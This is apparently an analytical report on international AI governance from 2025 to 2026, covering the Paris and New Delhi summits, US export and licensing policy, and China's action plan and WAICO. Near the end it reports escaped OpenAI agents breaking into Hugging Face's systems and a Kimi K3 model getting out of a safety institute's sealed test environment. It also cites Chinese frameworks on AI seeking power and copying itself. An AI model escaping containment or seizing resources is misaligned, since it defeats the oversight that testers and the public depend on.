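Safety researchers thought the summit had given up too much on safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that risk was "not so much deprioritised as excised". Organisations that wanted to present new security threats or the companies' safety frameworks had to hire rooms in hotels around Paris, and the International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. The opening speaker dismissed existential risk as science fiction, and, in Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, the summit offered little on AI's present harms either. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on extreme risks, urged countries not to sign the text because it was too vague. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

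Tasioulas, Cofone and Green also saw a missed opportunity, but in their case because the leading democracies had not agreed on a common approach to regulation. They welcomed the move away from the "AI safety" rhetoric of Bletchley, which in their view had concentrated on existential threats, and towards human rights, inclusion, sustainability and work. They disagree with the safety researchers about how likely a catastrophe is and whether preparing for one takes attention from harms that people already suffer. Paris was a poor test of the second point, because governments turned most of their attention away from catastrophe there, yet people worried about rights and jobs got a platform and some observatories, with no new duty on any company.

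Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed a separate process for the security of the most advanced models, closely involving technical experts, rather than an attempt to refocus the summits on safety. He feared that covering extreme risks, inclusion and industrial growth in one meeting would water down all three. He also thought the United States would find a separate process easier to accept because it would not require broad rules for the whole economy. Events the following year only partly supported this view. American officials kept working with other countries' institutes on testing methods, but declined to back the second International AI Safety Report.

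Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on the UN and other existing bodies.

### The G7 and New Delhi

Like France, the G7 changed the subject. In 2023 it had set out to promote guardrails for advanced AI. In June 2025 its leaders met at Kananaskis, Canada, and issued a statement on AI and prosperity that does not contain the word "safety". They concentrated on helping governments and small businesses adopt AI, and on the energy it consumes. The United States and the United Kingdom both supported the statement. Counting words is a crude test, but the leaders of seven countries with considerable expertise on the risks of advanced AI chose not to discuss those risks in their main text on AI.

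India went further in the same direction at the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, which was the first in a developing country. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) contrasts the earlier summits' attention to frontier risks with India's emphasis on economic growth, social inclusion and sustainability. Investment was again prominent. Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported a "$200 billion boost" alongside the declaration.

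The New Delhi declaration has seven pillars, which its drafters called "chakras". They cover access to AI resources, economic growth, secure and trusted systems, science, social empowerment, skills, and resilience and energy efficiency. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* notes that the principles are voluntary, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* says they emphasise respect for national sovereignty, among other things.

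The number of signatories again grew after the event. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) divides the first total of 88 into 86 countries and two international organisations. A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) listed 89 countries and the EU. Vikaspedia's total of 91 includes countries and organisations.

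| Summit | Signatories of the main declaration | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries and the EU, by late February | Yes | Yes | Yes |

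The United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed the New Delhi text (Bhavsar, 2026, *88 Countries Adopt New Delhi Declaration On Trusted, Resilient & Efficient AI*). The American endorsement did not mean that the United States had changed its position on international rules, since Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected global governance of AI at the same summit. He had little to object to in the text because it was voluntary and stressed sovereignty.

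Britain's decision to sign is harder to reconcile with its stated reasons for not signing in Paris. None of the seven pillars is devoted to national security, and voluntary principles do not obviously provide the practical clarity on governance that ministers had asked for. The most visible difference is that the United States also signed this time. This makes Britain's official explanation less convincing, though it doesn't prove that Britain was following Washington a year earlier.

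AI companies also made new voluntary commitments in New Delhi to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to improve how they test their models in more languages and cultural settings. These commitments add nothing to the promise companies made earlier in Seoul to withhold a model if its risks were too severe.

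## Why did the United States reject global governance of AI, and what did it want instead?

On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". Sources differ on the next words. The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) has "in global governance of AI", while press reports have "and global governance", which would mean he rejected global governance itself as well as centralized control. Five months later, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said explicitly, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

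The administration still wanted to shape how other countries used AI. It wanted them to buy American systems, help keep advanced chips from China, and write their own national rules. America's AI Action Plan set out this policy on 23 July 2025, and Trump signed an order to promote AI exports the same day.

The United States argued, roughly, that central control slows innovation and that international bodies serve others' agendas, including China's. It also argued that the country that supplies the technology will set the standards anyway, and that the extreme risks that might justify global rules are overstated.

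### Central control and innovation

Kratsios told the Council that broad regulation stifles innovation and encourages centralisation, which makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". If one body could decide what every AI system may do, a government that captured it would gain enormous power, and no country could try different rules and show that they worked better.

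Kratsios made a commercial argument to ministers from the Asia-Pacific economies in South Korea in August 2025. He told them they could follow "the European model of fear and overregulation" and be left behind, or make a deal with the United States (Kratsios, 2025, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*). In New Delhi, he added that AI governance "must be local" because people's needs differ from place to place.

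Some outside observers share part of this worry. *AI on the Agenda*, an analysis of the Security Council debate by the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, says AI is evolving "faster than diplomatic consensus can form".

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI, but neither can issue binding rules, and the UN had not proposed to control AI centrally. The UN technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, replied that "these are not top-down power grabs" and that regulation would stay with sovereign states, according to *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, an NBC News report.

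Kratsios could answer that some governments wanted much more. At the same meeting, Panama's foreign minister called for "an international regulatory framework" for developing and deploying AI, and Guterres wanted "coherent global regulatory frameworks", with clear rules for military uses. Parts of non-binding texts can also become law, as the OECD's definition of AI did when the Council of Europe included it in its treaty. The American objection is therefore more convincing as a warning about where UN talks might lead than as a description of what the UN was doing in 2025.

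Kratsios also compared AI to nuclear power, which he thought fear had held back for decades. But the comparison can also support caution. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), an annotated edition of the plan from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, CNAS's Janet Egan observes that a couple of major accidents undid decades of nuclear progress. She fears that a large AI accident could do the same. Kratsios named lack of trust as one of two main obstacles to AI adoption in the United States, and said that policies protecting the public were necessary to earn that trust. He disagrees with many supporters of international rules less about whether AI needs rules than about who should write them.

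### Whose agendas do international bodies serve?

The plan's chapter on diplomacy lists the bodies that had proposed AI frameworks or strategies: the UN, OECD, G7, G20, International Telecommunication Union (the UN's telecommunications standards agency) and ICANN, which manages internet domain names. According to the copy of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA, a public database of AI policies, the administration thought too many of these efforts called for "burdensome regulations" or "vague 'codes of conduct'" that promoted cultural agendas at odds with American values. It also complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

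The plan's recommendations are milder than Kratsios's speech and do not include leaving any of these bodies. Under the plan, the State and Commerce Departments are to use the American position in them to argue for approaches that favour innovation and "counter authoritarian influence". The plan also supports cooperation among "like-minded nations".

The complaint about China applies to some of the listed bodies much more than others. China votes in the UN and its telecommunications agency, but it does not belong to the G7 or the OECD, whose members are mostly US allies. Trump's first administration had backed the OECD principles. Michael Depp of CNAS points out that the United States has itself proposed vague codes of conduct, including a declaration on the military use of AI. He considers the chapter "a rhetorical doubling down" on an old American scepticism rather than a new policy.

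Like the United States, Russia suspected that these forums favoured its rivals. Its delegate told the Security Council that the Council was the wrong place to discuss AI in general, partly because Western states had "a clear and unnatural overrepresentation" there. Complaints from both sides make it harder to believe that China controls the whole system, though they don't prove that the forums are fair.

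By rejecting the UN as a forum for governing AI, the United States also left that forum to other countries. Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, spoke just before Kratsios. He backed a central role for the UN and promised developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy. The administration said it would compete for those countries in the market rather than in UN meetings.

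### Exports in place of rules

The plan's introduction says that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". The reasoning is that a hospital system or ministry that builds on one country's chips, cloud services and models will also adopt the formats, security practices and default settings that come with them. Changing supplier later is expensive, so those choices last.

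Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS writes that Chinese companies such as Huawei often beat Western rivals to 4G and 5G mobile network contracts by bundling finance, equipment, services and support. He thinks the administration has learned from this.

Trump's order, published as the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), applies the same method to AI. Groups of companies apply to the Commerce Department with a "full-stack" package, which must contain:

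- chips, servers, data storage, cloud services and networking;
- systems for preparing and labelling data;
- AI models;
- security measures;
- applications for a particular use, such as farming or health care.

Applicants must also name their target countries, explain who will build, own and run the data centres, and comply with American export controls. Federal agencies can support the chosen packages with loans, guarantees, equity investment and insurance against political risk.

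The programme took more than a year to choose its first packages. Companies had submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026), released in July 2026. In November the Commerce Department picked 33 groups, including one led by the software company Salesforce. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because the administration had officially called all AI "Super Intelligence" since September. American diplomats will offer foreign buyers a "menu" of packages, and chosen packages get faster export reviews, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). A second phase lets companies seek support for a single deal without offering every layer.

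That change addresses a practical problem. Hyperdimensional's *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"*, a commentary on the order, describes much confusion inside and outside government about what "the stack" meant. Few buyers are likely to need all five layers at once, and many already have some of them.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway. Sales in countries where American firms had been losing to Chinese ones, or had not thought it worth bidding, would therefore be a better sign of success than the number of signed contracts.

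The larger objection is that allies would become dependent on the United States. Chilukuri sees a tension between calling for American "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology, since foreign governments already worry about relying on American cloud companies. They have watched Washington use its economic power in trade disputes and fear it will do the same with AI. Kratsios replied in New Delhi that American companies would build infrastructure that the buyer then owned: "They build it; it's yours." He called this "real AI sovereignty" and argued that no country could realistically make every layer of AI technology on its own.

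Market share is also a less secure route to influence than the plan suggests. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reports that in late 2024 Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to different models. In 2026 they had about 61% of usage among the top models there. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who compare and switch between models, so the figure doesn't describe AI use as a whole. Kratsios said that a billion people used the leading American platforms, more than three quarters of them outside the United States. Still, developers decide what other software is built on, so their choices matter a great deal for a strategy based on setting standards.

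Market standards would leave a gap even if they succeeded completely. Buyers choose a model for its price and how well it works for them. They have much less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers, such as a biological attack by another of the developer's customers. Market standards can therefore settle file formats and security certificates but leave open the question the Seoul ministers had raised, of when a model is too dangerous to release.

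### International controls the administration did want

The administration was willing to limit AI across borders when the limits applied to its adversaries. The plan calls for strong export controls on AI chips and the equipment that makes them, and for new controls on that equipment's parts. It also suggests using location-checking features on advanced chips to check that they have not reached a forbidden country.

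The plan expects allies to follow American restrictions on sales to China. If they sell China what American companies cannot, it recommends pressuring them with tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which lets the United States control foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. It also proposes agreements among groups of willing countries, so that the United States does not rely on "multilateral treaty bodies" alone.

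This is a form of international governance, with obligations and penalties, but the United States sets most of the terms. Geoff Gertz of CNAS doubted that allies would follow easily, because the United States had just reversed its policy on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China and many partners no longer knew what its strategy was. His colleague Emily Kilcrease wanted more rewards for cooperation, such as faster licences, because controls on foreign companies are the hardest to enforce.

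The Lawfare article argues that three years of chip controls failed to open a lasting gap and may have sped up China's progress. That is difficult to show because, although the gap did narrow, it might have narrowed faster if Chinese developers could have bought as many chips as they wanted.

### Are extreme risks overstated?

Kratsios told the Council that "ideological fixations" such as social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called existential risk" endangered progress. In New Delhi he argued that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. Vance had made a similar point in Paris about established companies.

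Bengio had addressed the same Council meeting about an hour earlier. He said that scientists still do not know how to design AI that will reliably follow instructions and avoid harming people, and that governments should plan for loss-of-control events "even if their probability is small". A government that prepares for unlikely disasters in other fields would need a reason to treat AI differently.

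The Action Plan is much closer to Bengio's position than Kratsios's speech was. It acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that experts often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. It also warns that the most powerful systems may soon create new risks of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It calls for CAISI, the renamed American safety institute, to test frontier models for these dangers, and for the Defense Department's research agency to work on understanding and controlling AI.

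The administration can reconcile the two texts by separating dangers officials can test for now, such as help with a weapon, from predictions that machines will escape human control. It can also argue that national agencies are better placed than the UN to do this testing, since much of the evidence is secret. Both points have some force. But the plan also predicts that the risks in American models today are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will have later. If that is right, testing American models would warn the United States about those risks but would not restrain the foreign models. Export controls might delay them. Beyond that, the administration would have to rely on its own defences or reach an agreement with the country concerned.

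### The offer to enforce the bioweapons ban

The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump made an offer at the UN General Assembly that seemed at odds with the US rejection of global AI governance. He said his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive role.

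The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Governments negotiated it during the Cold War, when the Soviet Union resisted inspections on its territory and many officials thought such weapons had little military value. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. Russia complained about the United States and Ukraine in 2022, and the Council declined to investigate.

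Biology is also harder to inspect than chemistry or nuclear technology. The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy a small sample and grow a new stock within days. From 1995 members negotiated a protocol that provided for declarations and visits to facilities. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing defence and commercial secrets. Supporters thought even imperfect inspections would deter some governments, because a cheat could not be sure of going undetected.

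Trump did not explain what data the AI would examine, who would run it or what would happen after it raised an alarm. A useful version might compare trade records, scientific papers, satellite pictures and orders for synthetic DNA to find laboratories whose purchases do not match their declared work. But it could not make a government let inspectors in, and shipping records would not show whether a scientist intends to make a vaccine.

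Government experts encountered this limit in the early 1990s, when they examined 21 possible ways to verify the convention. They found that none would be enough alone, although some combinations could help. AI would strengthen the measures that depend on analysing data, but by the experts' reasoning it would still have to be combined with declarations and visits.

The other difficulty is trust, because Russia and China would be unlikely to accept an accusation based on an American model's output if they could not see the model's training data. Bucknall and colleagues' advice to develop verification tools in the open would apply here too.

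The offer would use AI to enforce an existing weapons ban and would place no limit on AI, so it does not flatly contradict the rejection of global AI governance. It does show that the administration saw some value in international verification, which earlier American governments had opposed for this convention. But Kratsios, the official in charge of AI policy, gave the offer little visible support. He did not mention it to the Security Council the next day or in New Delhi in February 2026, and by then the convention still had no verification system.

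The Action Plan's proposals on biosecurity were more practical. Federally funded researchers would have to order synthetic DNA from companies that screen the sequence and the customer. The government would enforce this requirement rather than rely on voluntary promises. The administration also wanted allies to adopt the same checks. Screening would catch some criminals and careless buyers, but not a government that makes its own DNA.

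### More partnerships in 2026

In New Delhi, Kratsios dismissed the UN's new dialogue as one of many forums with "a general atmosphere of fear", and he announced more help for buyers of American AI. One scheme would include partner countries' own companies in the export packages, which partly addressed the worry about dependence, and another would send technical volunteers through the Peace Corps. Several American agencies and a new World Bank fund would help developing countries pay. The World Bank is also an international body, but it lends money and does not regulate AI.

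In December 2025, the State Department launched a parallel partnership called Pax Silica with allies such as Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom. It covers the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The members want to depend less on rivals for these goods, especially China, which refines most of the world's rare earth metals. In June 2026, American officials announced new initiatives to expand the partnership, according to Combs's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). A programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies followed two months later, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

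Pax Silica is close to what the Action Plan meant by an alliance. Members get better access to one another's materials and markets, which gives other countries a commercial reason to join. It isn't designed to address the questions about dangerous models that governments discussed at Bletchley and Seoul.

### Early access to models, or a licence?

At home, the administration moved towards the kind of control it had criticised. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine top AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order states that it does not create any licensing requirement.

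On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

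No law here required a company to get official permission before selling a product, as a licensing system would. But export law lets the government demand a licence before a company supplies certain technology to foreigners. Because an online model normally has users in many countries, a control on foreign access can become a control on release. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks will think hard before refusing a "voluntary" request.

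The administration's denial is narrowly correct, because the order does not require any company to submit a model. The administration also had a serious reason to act. The Lawfare article on chip controls accepts that export controls could be justified for a model like Anthropic's Mythos, which has strong hacking abilities and could help a hostile group attack banks or power networks if its safeguards failed.

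The method is harder to defend. Under an ordinary licensing law, a company knows what standard it must meet, how long the decision will take and where it can appeal. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). One analysis in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, called the breadth of the Anthropic order "unprecedented", and another said the episode showed a need for a more stable regulatory system. In New Delhi, Kratsios had named "regulatory certainty and clarity" as the second main condition for wider AI adoption in the United States.

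The episode also weakened the export offer. Just Security reports that India is hedging against relying heavily on American technology because Washington has moved away from a rules-based export system. A change of policy in Washington could cut India off from a closed model that an American company runs on its own servers, even though a data centre that India owns will keep running. Kratsios's promise of ownership is most convincing for models whose weights the buyer can download and keep, and many of the most popular models of that kind are Chinese.

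## What did China propose, and how was it received?

On 26 July 2025, China published its own AI plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, three days after the White House published America's AI Action Plan. The two governments wanted to win over many of the same countries. The United States offered to sell them American systems, while China offered training, open models and a new international organisation, and said the UN should lead.

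China's 2025 proposals built on two years of diplomacy. President Xi Jinping put forward a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-led resolution on capacity building, or helping poorer countries get the skills, data and computing power to use and govern AI.

### The 13 points of the action plan

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has no list of signatories, no deadlines and no penalties. Most of its sentences begin with "we need to", "we encourage" or "we support", so it is hard to say what would count as breaking it. Some of its points could still restrain a developer if a government turned them into rules.

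| Points | Subject | Could they restrain a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Faster innovation and wider use of AI in industry | No; they concern growth |
| 4 | Power supply, networks, data centres and computing power | No; it concerns access |
| 5 | Open-source software and models | Slightly, through safety guidelines |
| 6, 7 | Data, energy and the environment | Somewhat, through privacy rules and efficiency standards |
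| 8 | Technical standards | Yes, where a law or a large buyer requires them |
| 9 | AI in public services | Only suppliers to the public sector, through regular safety assessments |
| 10 | Safety | Yes |
| 11, 12, 13 | The UN, capacity building, and dialogue among companies and researchers | No; they concern access and cooperation |

Point 10 calls for "timely risk assessment", a system for testing AI, and "categorized and tiered management approaches", which presumably means stricter treatment of riskier systems. It also calls on countries to share information about threats and explore ways to trace how people use AI services. A national law along these lines could delay or stop a release. But the plan doesn't specify which risks are severe, what test result would be unacceptable, or who would decide. It doesn't mention biological weapons, and it covers loss of control only under a general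 principle of "ensuring safety and controllability". In this respect it is closer to the Paris statement than to the Seoul ministers' statement.

Point 5 promotes "cross-border open-source communities" and the "open flow of non-sensitive technology resources". The word "non-sensitive" lets each government hold back whatever it considers sensitive, which American officials could say includes advanced chips. The same point calls for "technical safety guidelines for open-source communities". Such guidelines, and the tracing that point 10 proposes, would have little effect once a model's weights are public, as with DeepSeek's R1. The plan does not resolve this tension between open release and control.

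Point 8 supports the role of three standards bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union, and emphasises "the role of the industry" in writing technical standards faster. These standards are usually voluntary, but a hospital or ministry can refuse to buy products that don't meet them. Companies that help write a standard tend to have products that already comply.

In point 11 of its plan, China asks countries to "take the U.N. as the main channel" and to support the early start of the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue. China also insists on respect for national sovereignty, so a government that disliked a UN rule could cite the plan when rejecting it.

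The promises to developing countries are the most concrete. Point 4 mentions helping the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". Point 12 encourages leading AI countries to build infrastructure, set up joint laboratories, run training and produce shared data sets. It also proposes "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", through which one country would presumably accept tests done in another. This could help a country with no testers of its own, if it trusts the country that ran the test, and developers would go through fewer tests.

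China's later plans kept this emphasis. In July 2026 its economic planning agency and other departments issued a plan for cooperation in eight areas. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists five of them: data, computing power, open source, applications and digital talent.

### A World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, at the opening of the 2025 conference. More than 1,000 representatives from over 40 countries and international organisations attended, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Li said global AI governance was fragmented and needed rules with broad support. The risks he mentioned were AI's false statements, deepfakes and the technology's proliferation. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter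 Western Dominance* reports that he also warned of an AI "monopoly".

Xi then promoted the idea at the leaders' meeting of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies that includes the United States. The session took place in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where the organization will have its seat. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) names Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Russia among the signatories. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) adds Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian members.

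Eight more countries signed two weeks later: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Cao and Sun (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua that by 9 November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify. WAICO was not yet fully operating, since China's foreign ministry was still promising to get it running.

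According to *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (Sun and Zhou, 2026), another Xinhua report, WAICO's priority will be capacity building through training, joint research and exchanges between officials. It will match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encourage them to build open-source projects together. It will also support the UN and help carry out the Global Digital Compact.

None of this gives WAICO power over safety. Its founding agreement sets a goal of steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", but neither the ministry nor Xinhua mentions any right to test a model, inspect a data centre or penalise a member. Sun and Zhou report an assurance that joining will not unnecessarily limit a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others. WAICO is therefore closer to a combined development agency and trade fair than to the nuclear inspectorate Guterres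 had taken as a model for AI.

The organization could still contribute to safety indirectly, for instance by training officials who later write binding rules in their own countries. If its members agreed on limits for frontier models, those limits would apply mostly to Chinese companies, because China, the host, is the only member named so far with companies close to the frontier.

WAICO also fits poorly with China's wish to make the UN the main channel for AI governance, because it is an independent organisation outside the UN, although Guterres attended the signing. It also adds another body to a field where Chinese officials complain that too many are working without coordination.

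### Ma Zhaoxu at the Security Council

In a speech on 24 September 2025, Chinese vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu attacked technology controls and called for human control of AI. According to the United Nations transcript, he urged countries to "firmly oppose unilateralism and protectionism", avoid "overstretching the concept of national security" and "eliminate artificially imposed technological barriers". He also rejected "high fences around a small yard", a phrase similar to one the Biden administration had used for strict controls on a narrow set of technologies. Ma did not name the United States, but he was clearly referring to its controls on advanced chips.

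He then said that AI must remain under human control and that countries should prevent lethal autonomous weapons from operating without human intervention. He asked all countries, "major countries in particular", to be careful with military AI to avoid an arms race. He also wanted the Council to pay attention to terrorists and criminal networks that might misuse AI.

These demands are harder to combine than Ma suggested. If terrorists could cause a disaster with AI, governments have good reason to keep some of the technology from some buyers, and doing so creates a barrier. China's own action plan allows for such barriers by limiting free exchange to "non-sensitive" resources. So the disagreement with Washington is largely about which technologies are sensitive and whether one country may decide that alone.

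### The case that China wants influence and chips

Sceptics can point out that nearly every Chinese proposal would also help China. The action plan's second point calls on countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers", long before the plan addresses safety. ANSI, which coordinates technical standards in the United States, says in *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) that the plan "reflects China's ambition to shape global AI governance" at a time of growing technological competition. Outlook Business calls WAICO a bid to challenge American influence over AI rules.

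China also has a commercial interest. Zhang (2026), in *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系*, an overview for Xinhua, describes open-source AI as the common wealth of humanity and cites DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen as examples. Zhang also notes with satisfaction that companies such as Siemens and Airbnb have turned to Chinese models. An organisation in Shanghai that introduces buyers to suppliers would probably bring companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba more customers.

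Beijing has also shown little enthusiasm for slowing AI development. When Anthropic called for a slowdown in 2026, the state newspaper Global Times dismissed the idea as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline carried with The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

This evidence makes it likely that China wants influence and better access to technology. It is weaker evidence about whether China's safety concerns are sincere, because American proposals serve American companies just as well. Promoting global governance is also an indirect way to loosen chip controls, since neither the UN nor WAICO can order the United States to allow sales. It may have more effect on third countries, by persuading them that the controls are why they lack AI.

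### The case that China fears losing control

The best evidence of genuine concern comes from documents written mainly for Chinese regulators and companies, because Beijing has less reason to use them to impress foreigners. A September 2024 safety framework, drawn up under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, explicitly described a scenario in which humans lose control of AI. It said no one could rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control.

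An expanded version of China's domestic framework, published in September 2025, describes the scenario more specifically. The Straits Times reports that it warns of a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, after which AI might acquire resources and seek power. It also adds a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the regulator's website later said was meant to guard against threats to human survival. China described the danger less openly in the action plan, its main proposal to the world, which came out two months before the new framework and contains nothing so specific.

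The regulator addressed some of this concern in May 2026, when it issued joint guidelines on AI agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the security risks. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over the agent's decisions. That July, Xi said AI should "always remain under human control". According to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), a newer safety framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend.

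Chinese leaders also had two recent incidents to consider, both reported by The Straits Times. In July 2026, escaped OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the sealed environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. The second incident made it harder to treat loss of control as a problem only for American companies.

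The strongest language so far appeared on 16 November 2026 in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing added that during an "intelligence explosion", usually understood as AI improving itself ever faster, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival.

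Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The same post gives reasons for caution. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers read the key term more loosely, as "intelligence burst". The essay also does not call for slowing down.

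Its remedies are much milder than its warning. 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), a reissue of the closing part on the journal's website, calls for safety red lines and permanent human control of AI. But it opposes a single regulatory template for all countries and does not say where the red lines should be. It recommends that governments start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, because rivals will not reach a full agreement soon and need to build trust first. That is a reasonable way to build trust, but it postpones work on the danger that most alarmed Qing Yuan.

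The essay also supports the sceptics. Qing Yuan argues that repeated rounds of unilateral export controls and exclusive clubs that bypass the UN have destroyed the trust countries would need for joint risk assessment and controls on military AI. This could be a sincere explanation of why cooperation on safety has stalled, or an attempt to obtain chips in exchange for cooperation.

The evidence fits a mixture of the two explanations of China's motives. Beijing appears to be worried about losing control of AI, and it also wants chips, customers and influence. It makes specific demands of developers in its domestic documents but almost none in its international proposals. China's domestic standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, but The Straits Times notes that China has not proposed the independent monitors inside companies that Anthropic advocates. China would give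 better evidence of its intentions by agreeing to an international duty that burdens its own developers, such as letting foreign experts test a model before its release.

### Why developing countries joined and Western ones stayed away

Western governments have mostly stayed out of WAICO. Neither the United States nor Canada was a founder, and the three European founders that TNW names are Russia, Belarus and Serbia. Few large American technology companies attended the Shanghai conference in 2026. At a UN meeting the week before the signing, American officials again argued against heavy regulation, while Chinese officials presented their country's cheap open models as a public good.

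Rich democracies had little to gain by joining, because they already belong to the OECD or the G7 and do not need China's training courses. Membership would also lend support to an organisation that China founded and hosts, and the White House had complained about Chinese influence on surveillance standards only days before Li's speech. Analysts cited by TNW describe WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks such as the G7 process and the EU's AI Act.

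China's proposals appeal to many developing countries for practical reasons. According to World Bank figures cited by Qing Yuan, a few developed countries have 87% of large models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of AI venture capital. Algeria's foreign minister told the Security Council that Africa has 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data. A country in that position may reasonably care more about computing power than about the risks of the next frontier model. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" that the AI race is leaving behind.

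Pakistan gave the clearest political support. Its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, spoke immediately before Ma and called the Chinese-led resolution of 2024 a "landmark achievement". He said AI must not become "a tool of coercion or technological monopoly". The Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a regional group that includes Russia, India and Pakistan, has also adopted China's language. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces a text in which the group's leaders agreed to coordinate their AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, almost exactly as Ma had proposed at the UN.

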